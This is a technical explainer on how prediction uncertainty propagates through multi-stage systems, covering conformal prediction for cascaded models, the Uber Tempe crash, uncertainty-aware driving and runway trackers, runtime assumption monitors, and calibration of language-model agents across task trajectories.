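Suppose a model predicts air fares, and its developer wants an interval that contains the true fare 90% of the time. Split conformal prediction, the common version of the method, has four steps.

1. The developer chooses a score that measures how wrong a prediction is. For a fare, the usual choice is the absolute error.
2. The developer computes this score on held-out examples, which the model did not see in training. Here there are 99 past flights.
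3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at rank ⌈(n + 1) × target⌉, where n is the number of examples and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and a 90% target, this is the 90th smallest error, say €40.
4. For each new flight, the system outputs the predicted fare plus or minus €40.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out examples and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. This holds, for instance, if they are independent draws from the same source. Under this assumption, the new flight's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model produces wide intervals. With fewer than nine held-out examples, the rank for a 90% target exceeds n and the interval is infinite.

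The 90% coverage is an average over flights, so it doesn't apply to any particular flight. The same ±€40 could cover 99% of ordinary flights but only 63% of holiday flights, and if a quarter of flights are holiday flights, overall coverage would still be 90%. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of held-out examples. With 99 examples in the set, the finished system's true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. If fares drift, the old errors are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

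When the procedure produces a set of options instead of an interval, a robot can use the size of the set to decide when to ask for help.

### Why an interval for each component is not enough

Suppose the fare predictor has two stages. The first model forecasts demand for a flight, and the second turns that forecast into a fare. Given the true demand, the second model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €10, so its 90% interval is about ±€16. Errors in the demand forecast independently shift the predicted fare, with a standard deviation of €40. The total error has a standard deviation of √(10² + 40²), or about €41, so the ±€16 interval contains the true fare only 31% of the time.

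The second model's interval is correct when the model is given the true demand, as it was in its developer's tests. In the running system the model receives a forecast instead, so its interval is centred on the fare for the wrong level of demand.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, measured how severe this problem is in a real system. The first component estimates depth from indoor photographs in the Matterport3D collection. The second, trained on true depth maps, takes the depth maps for two photographs and predicts how much the views overlap. They used 500 examples to set the intervals and 5,000 to test them.

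They also tried two methods designed for changing data, applying both to the second component alone. One gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble the inputs the component receives in the running system. The other, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), normally widens its intervals after misses and narrows them after hits. With a 90% target, reweighting covered the true overlap in only 27.5% of cases and ACI in only 19.6%. Reweighting corrects for the kind of depth map the second component receives, but the component still predicts the overlap for a depth map that may be wrong.

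The simplest solution is to apply conformal prediction to the whole system as if it were one model. This gave 90.9% coverage. But it requires examples that pair the original input with the final correct answer, which developers who train components separately may not have.

### A repair for components tested separately

Gong and colleagues' solution uses separate test data for each component. Let U be the change in the final prediction when the first component's output replaces the true intermediate value. Let W be the second component's error when it receives the true value. The system's error is at most U + W, by the triangle inequality.

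The developer can estimate U from the first component's test data and W from the second's, even if the two datasets share no examples. A 90% interval can allow U and W to each exceed their limits 5% of the time, or divide the 10% differently. The method tries the possible divisions and keeps the one with the smallest total.

The resulting intervals are safe but too wide, because they allow for both errors being large at once and in the same direction. To narrow them, Gong and colleagues grouped test data with similar intermediate values into clusters and set a separate width for each cluster. The table shows their results for a 90% target, including results from a simulated system.

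| Method | Simulated: coverage | Simulated: width | Indoor images: coverage | Indoor images: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second component only, reweighted | 74.6% | 0.78 | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| Second component only, ACI | 71.1% | 0.74 | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| Whole system as one model | 89.8% | 1.10 | 90.9% | 1.14 |
| Separate data, one width for all | 99.7% | 2.01 | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Separate data, width set by cluster | 94.5% | 1.37 | 90.8% | 1.22 |

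The clustered version nearly matches the whole-system method on the indoor images without needing the data that method requires. It looks worse at lower targets, covering 79% of cases on the simulated system when the target was 50%. Its guarantee is also doubtful, because the clusters held only about ten examples on average, and the rank rule would need at least 19 examples in each of the two matching clusters to give a finite 90% interval. Gong and colleagues also found that using too many clusters pushed coverage below the target.

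Even the intervals with good coverage are nearly useless here. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, as such ratios normally do, an interval 1.14 wide rules out very little. The depth estimates were apparently too poor for this task, which calibration could reveal but not fix.

### A repair that finds the weak stage

*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2025) assumes that the developer has complete examples, each with the original input, the true intermediate value and the correct final answer. The method uses the intermediate value to work out which stage is causing the errors and to keep coverage up when one stage deteriorates.

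For each example, they compute the system's total error R and the second model's error R₂ when it receives the true intermediate value. The first model's contribution is the difference in size between them:

$$\Delta R_1 = \lvert R_2 - R \rvert, \qquad R \le \Delta R_1 + R_2.$$

If the first part exceeds its limit with probability at most c, and the second with probability at most d, adding the two limits gives an interval with coverage of at least 1 − c − d. Adding two 90% limits therefore guarantees only 80% coverage, though actual coverage is often higher. In the two-stage fare example, with the shift in the predicted fare as the first part, the sum would be about ±€82 and cover 95% of cases, whereas ±€68 would be enough for 90%.

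This way of dividing the error can hide a mistake in the first stage. Suppose the true fare is €100, and the second model predicts €110 from the true demand and €90 from the forecast. Using the forecast changes the prediction by €20, which is the U in Gong and colleagues' method. But both predictions are wrong by €10, so ΔR₁ is zero and the method attributes none of the error to the first model. Such cases may matter little over many examples, but the attribution can be misleading for a single failure.

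To avoid needlessly wide intervals, Zhang and colleagues multiply the two limits by factors a and b between 0 and 1, and choose the factors on a second held-out set. For each pair of factors, they test whether the miss rate could be above the allowed 10%. With 100 examples, a pair passes at their stricter setting only if it produces at most 5 misses. They test the pairs in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, which keeps the chance of accepting any pair whose miss rate is above 10% below a chosen level. If no pair passes, the system gives no interval, which is a sign that a stage may need retraining.

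That limit is 10% at the stricter setting, but the suggested default is 30%. At the default, the developer can be only 70% sure that the chosen intervals reach the promised coverage, even when the data are stable.

In their simulations, noise increased slowly or suddenly in one of the two stages. The table compares the method with conformal prediction on the whole system and with Gong and colleagues' clustered version, all with a 90% coverage target. Each cell gives coverage, with average width in brackets. In the first row, Zhang and colleagues used somewhat different settings for their own method.

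| Change in the data | Whole system as one model | Zhang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (1.99) | 94% (2.36) | 99% (3.16) |
| First stage, slow | 73% (2.37) | 84% (2.99) | 92% (3.91) |
| First stage, sudden | 69% (2.95) | 80% (3.97) | 92% (5.92) |
| Second stage, slow | 87% (2.01) | 93% (2.43) | 98% (3.16) |
| Second stage, sudden | 84% (2.10) | 90% (2.49) | 98% (4.37) |

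With stable data, there is little reason to split the error, because treating the system as one model reaches the target with the narrowest intervals. Allowing an extra 5 points of misses in the test brings the split method to nearly the same result, 90% coverage at a width of 2.02. When the first stage changes, the split method loses less coverage but still falls well short of 90%. Much of its advantage probably comes from its intervals being 26% to 34% wider in those two rows.

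The attribution worked well in a simulation where the first stage changed abruptly. Retraining only the first model narrowed the intervals by 24.6 units, compared with 25.3 for retraining both, so the developer could have skipped retraining the second model.

Zhang and colleagues also built an adaptive version, which recalculates the limits from a moving window of recent data and raises the factor for whichever stage has recently had larger errors. They tested it on US used-car prices, which jumped in 2020 when the pandemic disrupted production. One model forecast supply-chain indicators six months ahead, and another turned them into a price index. The target coverage was 80%, but ACI reached only 58% and conformal PID control, another adaptive method, reached 60%. The split method stayed much closer to the target, but its intervals were wider, averaging 19.0 compared with 15.7 for ACI and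 18.5 for conformal PID control.

A third alternative, online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes, weakens the case for the split method. It reached 84% coverage at an average width of only 15.7. Zhang and colleagues object that its intervals swung between narrow and wide even in calm years, which makes any single interval hard to interpret. That objection is fair, but coverage and average width alone don't show that the split method is better.

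On forecasts of Apple's share price, the split method's worst coverage over any 100 observations was 89%, compared with 86% for ACI and a target of 90%. The two methods' intervals were almost exactly the same width. When only the distribution of the original inputs changed, the split method had no advantage and its intervals were wider on average.

The proof of the adaptive version's long-run guarantee counts a step as a success when the system gives no interval, so a system could meet its coverage target while often declining to answer. Longer chains are also harder to handle, because five stages with ten possible factors each give 100,000 combinations to test. Agents that take many steps pose a further problem because their errors depend on one another.

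### When only published error rates are available

Sometimes a developer has no test data for the combined system and only knows how well similar components have performed elsewhere. *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) simulated this situation for software that finds and repairs security flaws. A detector marks code samples as vulnerable, a fixer tries to repair them, and the same detector checks the result.

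The detector's recall is the share of vulnerable samples it finds. Under Mezzi and colleagues' assumptions, the share of all vulnerable samples that the system repairs is this recall multiplied by the fixer's success rate. Suppose there are 1,000 vulnerable samples, the recall is 0.74 and the fixer succeeds half the time. The detector finds 740 samples, and the fixer repairs 370 of them. The final check then misses 26% of the 370 failed repairs, or about 96. Leaving false alarms aside, 466 of the 740 samples sent for repair pass the check, an apparent success rate of 63%. But the system has repaired only 37% of the original 1,000, and about 356 samples that are still vulnerable count as safe, made up of the 260 the detector missed and the 96 failed repairs that passed the check.

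Recall itself is uncertain, so Mezzi and colleagues collected 2,328 reported values from 115 publications. These ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74. They then used probability bounds analysis, which works out the limits for every distribution with that minimum, maximum and mean. For a fixer with a nominal success rate of 0.50, this gave a system success rate between 0.03 and 0.50.

They applied the same method to AIBugHunter, a tool that combines a detector with a reported recall of 0.86 and a fixer with a reported accuracy of 0.44. Its developers had tested the two parts separately. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.38. The simulation gave a range from 0.03 to 0.47.

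The low end of these ranges is the fixer's success rate multiplied by 0.07, the worst recall in the literature. It is less alarming than it looks because AIBugHunter's detector has a reported recall of 0.86. How far that 0.86 would fall on unfamiliar code matters more, but results from other detectors give only a loose idea of this. The 0.47 at the top of the range is presumably due to random variation in the simulation, because under the formula the system can't do better than the fixer's 0.44.

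The model also leaves out some ways a real system could fail. Mezzi and colleagues assume that the fixer never damages sound code and that the detector judges repaired code as accurately as the original. They did not test a working pipeline, so their results show how sensitive such a system is to its detector, but not how often real systems fail.

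## Self-driving cars and runway monitoring: judging a component's uncertainty by what the system does with it

On 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the recorded data to reconstruct what the software had detected and predicted. The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

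### How a change of class discarded a track

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the locations where sensors had already detected it) and a typical goal for its class. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was generally to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier tracking history. The software also assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as static.

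In Tempe, the software changed its classification of the woman many times. It first classified her as a vehicle from radar data, then 0.4 seconds later as "other" from lidar (laser sensor) data. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, it alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other". After each change it predicted that she would stay where she was, and when a class lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane to the left of the SUV. It then classified her as a bicycle, and again predicted first that she would stay where she was and then that she would travel along that lane. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, it classified her as "other", partly in the SUV's lane, and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle fully in the SUV's path, and steering around her was no longer possible.

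The planner therefore had no predicted path for her that crossed the road. The sensors had reported her position for more than four seconds, but the prediction did not use those positions because her classification kept changing. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design did not account for jaywalking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes.

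A better account of uncertainty might not have prevented the death. By design, the software suppressed braking for one second after it detected the emergency, and it would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations of the crash that Volvo simulated. The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity.

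### Two measures of a forecast's uncertainty

Information about uncertainty from the perception module helps only if it changes how the planner drives. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) judge uncertainty measures by this test in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*. An extended version of their paper applies the test to two systems, one for driving and one for aircraft about to land.

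The driving system has three components and runs on nuScenes, a collection of real driving data from Boston and Singapore. A forecaster called Trajectron++ predicts how the nearest other road user will move, a planner selects a path for the self-driving car, and a controller refines that path. The forecast is a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, or modes, each with its own probability. One mode might represent another car turning left, and a second mode the same car going straight.

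Deglurkar and colleagues compute two measures of uncertainty from this forecast, both scaled from 0 to 1. One is the entropy of the most likely mode, which is high when that mode covers a wide area. The other is the entropy over the modes, which is high when several have similar probabilities. If a car is equally likely to turn or go straight, but the forecast for each path is precise, the first measure is low and the second is high.

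The planner chooses the candidate path with the lowest weighted sum of five costs: collision, distance from the goal, sideways deviation from the lane, deviation from the lane's direction, and control effort. The baseline planner uses neither entropy measure but still receives the modes and their probabilities, so the comparison concerns the effect of adding a summary number to a planner that already has some information about uncertainty.

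Two other designs use the number, σ, to weight the planner's costs. The agent-avoiding planner gives more weight to the collision cost as σ rises, so the car keeps further from other agents when the forecast is uncertain. The lane-keeping planner is supposed to rely less on an uncertain forecast and more on staying in its lane. It multiplies the collision and goal costs by σ and the other three costs by 1/(1 − σ).

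With that formula, even a perfectly good uncertainty measure would produce bad plans. The weight on collisions relative to lane-keeping is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.09 at σ = 0.1, 0.25 at σ = 0.5 and 0.09 again at σ = 0.9. The planner therefore treats a fairly certain forecast the same as a very uncertain one, and at σ = 0 it ignores collisions altogether. In the tests, it did best at a σ of about 0.5.

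### From a requirement on the system to one on a component

Suppose the developer requires the probability that the cost of the car's path exceeds a limit c to stay below α. To work out what this demands of the forecaster, Deglurkar and colleagues use an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Given the contract for the whole system and the contract for the planner and controller, they derive what the forecaster must guarantee:

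$$\sum_z \sum_l P(\mathrm{cost} > c \mid l, z)\,P(l \mid z)\,P(z) < \alpha.$$

Here z is the type of situation, in this case whether the other road user is within 5 metres. The term l combines the reported uncertainty with whether the forecast's error is below a threshold. The first factor describes how the planner and controller perform, the middle factor describes the forecaster, and the last gives the frequency of each situation. The inequality limits the middle factor.

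Suppose one forecast in ten is bad. The planner exceeds the cost limit in 2% of cases when the forecast is good, in 5% when it is bad but marked as uncertain, and in 30% when it is bad and marked as certain. If q is the share of bad forecasts marked as certain, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.25q), or 0.023 + 0.025q. With α at 0.03, q must be below 0.28, so the forecaster must mark more than 72% of its bad forecasts as uncertain. If a more careful planner reduces the 30% to 10%, the failure rate is at most 0.028, and the system meets its requirement however the forecaster marks its bad forecasts.

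Deglurkar and colleagues tested the real planners on 12,452 situations, keeping each forecast fixed and setting σ by hand to values between 0 and 1. With the agent-avoiding planner, a higher σ made the paths safer, as measured by the smallest distance to other road users, but worsened the holistic cost, which combines all five of the planner's costs. A requirement on safety alone is therefore easier to meet with a forecaster that always reports high uncertainty, while a requirement on holistic driving limits how often the forecaster can do so.

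### Runway objects and a badly calibrated detector

The second system uses cameras on a Boeing aircraft to warn the pilot about vehicles on the runway. A detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes over time and computes the probability that each object exists.

A baseline tracker ignores the detection confidences and starts a track when detections appear in enough frames. The Naive tracker converts each confidence to odds and multiplies the odds across frames. Starting from even odds, five frames at 0.7 give odds of about 69 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. If those detections are right only half the time, the correct odds are still even, so small calibration errors grow quickly across frames. The Regression and Histogram trackers use the mean and variance of recent confidences, and learn from earlier data how strongly to respond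 to them.

In 12 landing scenarios, large errors in the tracker's final probability became more common as the detector's calibration error rose, most sharply for the Naive tracker. The Regression and Histogram trackers tolerated more miscalibration, so a developer who uses either can put less work into calibrating the detector. Deglurkar and colleagues conclude that testing a component's calibration on its own is not enough.

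The experiment supports that conclusion less directly than it seems to, because calibration error is computed separately for each track. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector gives every box a confidence of 0.7, and the boxes in any one track are either all correct or all incorrect. Each correct track then has a calibration error of 0.3 and each incorrect track an error of 0.7, even though the detector's overall calibration error is zero. The per-track measure therefore partly reflects how hard an object is to identify.

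### How much disturbance a design tolerates

The contract concerns one link in the chain. To compare whole systems, Deglurkar and colleagues disturb the input and find every disturbance that the system can tolerate:

$$S = \{\,\varepsilon : \mathrm{E}[C(f(p_\varepsilon(x)))] < c\,\}.$$

In this formula, x is the input, p_ε(x) is the input after disturbance ε, f is the whole system, and C is the cost. The robustness score is the size of S as a share of all disturbances considered. For driving, ε changes the last acceleration and steering rate in the other road user's recorded history. Costs in the table are in hundredths and are relative to the cost of a system that receives the other road user's true future path. Lower costs and higher robustness are better.

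| Uncertainty measure and planner | Holistic cost | Holistic robustness | Safety cost | Safety robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.44 | 0.092 | 0.46 | 0.036 |
| Most likely mode, agent-avoiding | −0.76 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.036 |
| Most likely mode, lane-keeping | −0.49 | 1.0 | 7.77 | 0 |
| Entropy over modes, agent-avoiding | 2.90 | 0.084 | −2.63 | 0.073 |
| Entropy over modes, lane-keeping | −0.19 | 1.0 | 8.28 | 0 |

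Neither uncertainty measure is better in general. With the agent-avoiding planner, the entropy over modes gives the best safety results but worse holistic driving than the baseline. The entropy of the most likely mode gives the lowest holistic cost with the same planner. Lane-keeping stays below the holistic cost limit under every disturbance considered but has the worst safety costs. For each type of cost, at least one design has a lower cost and is more robust than the baseline, but no single design achieves this for both types.

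The safety differences are small on average. If the distances are in metres, the best design keeps the car about 3 centimetres further from others than the baseline does, and the lane-keeping designs bring it about 8 centimetres closer. A few dangerous situations could have little effect on averages over thousands of mostly harmless ones. The first agent-avoiding design scores 0 on holistic robustness, although its cost without any disturbance is well below the limit of 0.05. A disturbance counts as tolerable only if a statistical model fitted to 35 sampled disturbances gives at least a 90% probability that the cost is below the limit, so a low score can come from an uncertain estimate as well as from a fragile design.

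For the runway system, the disturbance makes every image brighter or darker. Each cell below gives the cost at normal brightness, then the robustness score.

| Tracker | Missed objects | False tracks | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no confidences | 0.217; 0.927 | 0.048; 0.798 | 0.395; 0 |
| Naive | 0.286; 0.218 | 0.032; 0 | 0.379; 0.315 |
| Regression | 0.227; 0.774 | 0.075; 0.556 | 0.398; 0.218 |
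| Histogram | 0.204; 0.823 | 0.079; 0.169 | 0.395; 0.185 |

The baseline tolerated the widest range of brightness for both missed objects and false tracks. Histogram missed slightly fewer objects at normal brightness but produced more false tracks, because it keeps tracks for longer and starts them on weaker evidence. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that changes in brightness degrade the detections themselves, which a tracker can do little to correct. The uncertainty-aware trackers scored higher on robustness for position error, but the limit was 0.39 and all four position-error values lay between 0.379 and 0.398, so a slightly different limit could change the ranking.

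### Combining monitors into one confidence

The analyses so far help a developer choose a design before the system runs. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to compute confidence in the system's safety while it runs. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system with a neural-network controller is safe, but the proof depends on assumptions. For an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, the proof might assume that the vehicle's position and heading lie in a certain region and that its motion and sensors match the engineers' model. For each assumption, a separate monitor estimates the probability that it holds, and a formula combines the estimates.

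If the two monitors report 0.9 and 0.8 and the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is the product, 0.72. An equally weighted average gives 0.85, which is too high because the probability that both hold can't exceed 0.8, the probability that the second holds. If the assumptions are dependent, the product can be too low. For example, if the first assumption fails only when the second also fails, both hold with probability 0.8.

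For the product, Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on ECE. If e₁ and e₂ are the monitors' largest calibration errors at any confidence level, and M₁ and M₂ are their outputs, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \max\left[4e_1e_2,\ \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\right].$$

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the limit is about 0.14. The limit for a weighted average is never below 0.5. Both proofs require the two assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known.

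These limits apply to the assumptions rather than to safety itself. A system can stay safe when an assumption fails, so the limit on the error in predicting safety is larger by an amount that reflects how often this happens. The limit on overconfidence does not need this increase, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill and on a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay a safe distance from a pipeline, though its fin sometimes jams. When the assumptions failed, the car still reached the top 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle kept a safe distance 6% of the time. The table shows how well each confidence estimate predicted safety.

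| Confidence | Car: ECE | Car: AUROC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the vehicle's state | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Monitor of the model's fit | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian update | 0.328 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.917 |

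For the car, the product had just over half the ECE of the better monitor, but for the underwater vehicle it barely improved on the state monitor. The last two methods need joint data on both monitors and both assumptions, much as conformal prediction on a whole system needs joint data. The Bayesian update was best at ranking the underwater cases but had the worst calibration of all on the car.

For a safety system, overconfidence matters more than underconfidence. In its worst bin, the product was about 18 percentage points too confident in both tests. Penalising overconfidence more heavily when calibrating the monitors removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle, but raised its ECE from 0.107 to 0.310. The same change barely changed the worst overconfidence on the car.

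### Better forecasts or better driving?

Deglurkar and colleagues score each plan on its own, without simulating how the car's choices affect what happens next. Closed-loop tests do simulate this, so a bad swerve leaves the car in a worse position for its next decision. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the distance between a planned path and a recorded one gives only limited evidence of safe driving. By that standard, recent work shows clearer gains in forecasts than in driving.

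*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) studies the information that a single class label leaves out. It compares Trajectron++ with HAICU, a forecaster built on the same network that also receives the probability of each class. Both send forecasts to a planner that keeps the car out of any area another vehicle might occupy, up to a chosen probability.

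Calibration affects the size of that area. If another car's position has a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction, a circle of radius 2.45 metres around the predicted position contains the car's centre 95% of the time. A forecaster that reports 0.5 metres halves the radius, and the circle contains the centre only 53% of the time. A forecaster that reports too large a standard deviation makes the planner swerve around empty road.

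On data that include class probabilities, HAICU's forecasts were more accurate than those of Trajectron++. Over three seconds, the closest of five sampled paths was off by an average of 0.63 metres for HAICU and 0.72 for Trajectron++. Over eight seconds, the errors were 5.00 and 5.62 metres, though assuming constant speed and direction gave 5.17. Shah and colleagues also report that HAICU generalised better to complex closed-loop scenarios in the nuPlan driving benchmark. But nuPlan does not supply class probabilities, so this result can't show that passing them on improved the driving.

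End-to-end models train perception, forecasting and planning together in one network, which leaves fewer places to inspect confidence. *SUPER-AD* (2025) adds perception uncertainty to a map that scores where the car can drive, and the planner uses it as guidance instead of simply excluding uncertain areas. The paper tests it on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real scenes in which other road users don't react to the car, so the test measures plan quality but not how traffic would respond.

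The clearest improvement in decisions comes from *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025). Its system, EnDfuser, generates 128 candidate paths from one view of the scene instead of a single plan. A simple safety rule based on those candidates raised the system's driving score by 1.7% on the simulated LAV benchmark. The gain is small, and the rule uses uncertainty about the car's own path, not about what its sensors have detected.

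## Language-model agents: why confidence at each step does not add up to confidence in the task

A language-model agent works through a task in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search, a call to a booking program or a message to the user. The environment returns an observation, and the model chooses its next action based on everything so far. The sequence of actions and observations is called a trajectory. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a mistake at step 3 can change which steps come after it, unlike in a self-driving car, where engineers fix the chain of components in advance.

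The user wants to know whether the whole task will succeed, but most methods for language models give a confidence in one output. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration at two levels. Step confidence is calibrated if, of the steps given confidence p, a share p achieve their local goal, such as finding the right calendar entry. An estimate of the task's success is calibrated if, of the runs given estimate r, a share r succeed. This has to hold separately at each step, among the runs that reach it, so that underconfidence early on can't cancel out overconfidence later.

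### Five sources of uncertainty

Lin and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty for agents. The first two in the table, noise and missing knowledge, are familiar, and the other three come from working in many steps with tools and other agents. The examples use the office assistant.

| Source | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric (noise or ambiguity in the task) | "My meeting with Anna" fits two meetings | Ask the user |
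| Epistemic (missing knowledge) | The model doesn't know the company's holidays | Look them up or hand over the task |
| Tools and environment | The calendar program returns an old copy | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Accumulated over the trajectory | A date misread at step 1 affects every later step | Go back and plan again |
| Other agents | Two agents agree because both trusted the same wrong email | Weigh claims by reliability and keep dissenting views |

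The five categories overlap, but they are worth separating because they need different responses. Uncertainty about a tool is aleatoric if the tool is erratic and epistemic if the agent lacks information about the tool's reliability. Accumulated uncertainty can be either.

### Why multiplying step confidences goes wrong

Multiplying step confidences, the obvious way to estimate confidence in the task, can fail even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task that depends on a single toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, the task's chance of success is 0.5. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task's chance of success is 0. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is calibrated, but the product is 0.25, which is wrong in both.

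For two steps, the exact probability depends on the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If a task requires two steps, each with a 0.9 probability of success, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the task succeeds with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 if the steps were independent. The difference is small, and the probability stays between 0.8 and 0.9 whatever the correlation. With twenty steps at 0.9 each, the product is 0.12, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9, and the correlations between pairs of steps are no longer enough to calculate it.

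There is a product that is always exact as long as the task succeeds only when every step does. It uses conditional probabilities:

$$R = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T.$$

R is the probability that the task succeeds, and q_t is the probability that step t succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. In the example, q₂ is 0.855 / 0.9 = 0.95. The second step succeeds 90% of the time overall but 95% of the time after a successful first step.

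The gap between the conditional probability q and the ordinary success rate p tends to grow along the trajectory. Let S be the chance that every step before a given one succeeded, and let ρ now be the correlation between that event and success at the given step. Then

$$q - p = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(1-S)}{S}}.$$

With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is 0.01 when 90% of runs are still free of errors and 0.06 when 20% are. A weak correlation can therefore have a large effect late in a long task.

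Estimating the conditional probabilities takes a lot of data, because only runs without an earlier error count. If every step has a 5% chance of failing, about 81 of 1,000 runs get through 49 steps without an error. An estimate of the failure rate at step 50 would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, about half the rate.

Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step gives too low an estimate of its chance of finishing the task when successes are positively correlated, and too high an estimate when the agent is overconfident. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of finishing is 35%, but an agent that states 95% confidence at each step would estimate 60%. To compare the two effects, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, 150 chains of four school maths problems, each chain in a single context. The model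 solved all four problems in 42% of the chains. Multiplying its actual success rates at the four positions gives 37%, but the product of its stated confidences averaged 84%. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 47 percentage points, while ignoring the correlation lowered it by 5. However, the four problems were unrelated, so there was little reason for the errors to be correlated.

### When agents repair their mistakes

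The product rule assumes that no later step can repair a failed one, but many agents retry. If a look-up works 80% of the time and the agent tries once more after a failure, with the same independent chance of success, it gets the information 96% of the time. The product rule would count a failed attempt followed by a successful one as a failed task, even if the task succeeded.

One solution, considered by Lin and colleagues, is to count a step as successful if the task can still be completed after it. A failed look-up that the agent can repeat is then no longer a failure, and the product holds by definition. In the coin example with opposite sides, heads would no longer make the first step a success, because it rules out success at the second. But nobody can directly observe during a run whether the task can still be completed, and estimating that is essentially the original problem of estimating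 the task's chance of success.

Another approach, which Lin and colleagues take from work by Tran-Truong and Le, models retries as movement between states. Suppose that an agent in normal operation has a 0.3 chance of finishing the task at each step, a 0.2 chance of making an error and a 0.5 chance of carrying on. After an error, it is equally likely to recover or to fail for good. Writing r for the chance of eventual success from each state gives

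$$r_{\text{normal}} = 0.3 + 0.5\,r_{\text{normal}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{error}}, \qquad r_{\text{error}} = 0.5\,r_{\text{normal}}.$$

The probability of success is 0.75 from normal operation and 0.375 after an error. If errors were permanent, the probability from normal operation would be 0.6. The model needs only a few transition probabilities, but it assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. That may not be true for an agent with a misread date in its context.

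### Measuring calibration along a trajectory

A tester can avoid the question of repairs by comparing the agent's estimates only with the final outcome, so no one has to judge individual steps. Lin and colleagues propose a measure that does this, called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At chosen checkpoints, such as after every step, the tester records the agent's current estimate of the probability that the task will succeed. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE of all these estimates, each compared with the outcome of its run. Runs with more checkpoints count more. Checkpoints from the same run share an outcome, so the tester must resample whole runs to get valid error margins.

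Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors at individual steps. Suppose 100 runs all have an estimate of 0.6 at step 1, and 70 of them succeed. Fifty of the runs finish successfully before step 5. The other 50 reach step 5, still with an estimate of 0.6, and 20 of them succeed. Across all 150 checkpoints the success rate is 90 / 150 = 0.6, so the TC-ECE is 0. But the agent is 10 percentage points underconfident at step 1 and 20 points overconfident at step 5.

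To find such errors, Lin and colleagues split the results by step and report a signed gap, the average estimate minus the success rate. The largest ECE at any step is a less reliable measure, because late steps have few runs and a small group has a sizeable ECE by chance. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated estimates, the largest step-level ECE was typically 2.2 times the pooled ECE.

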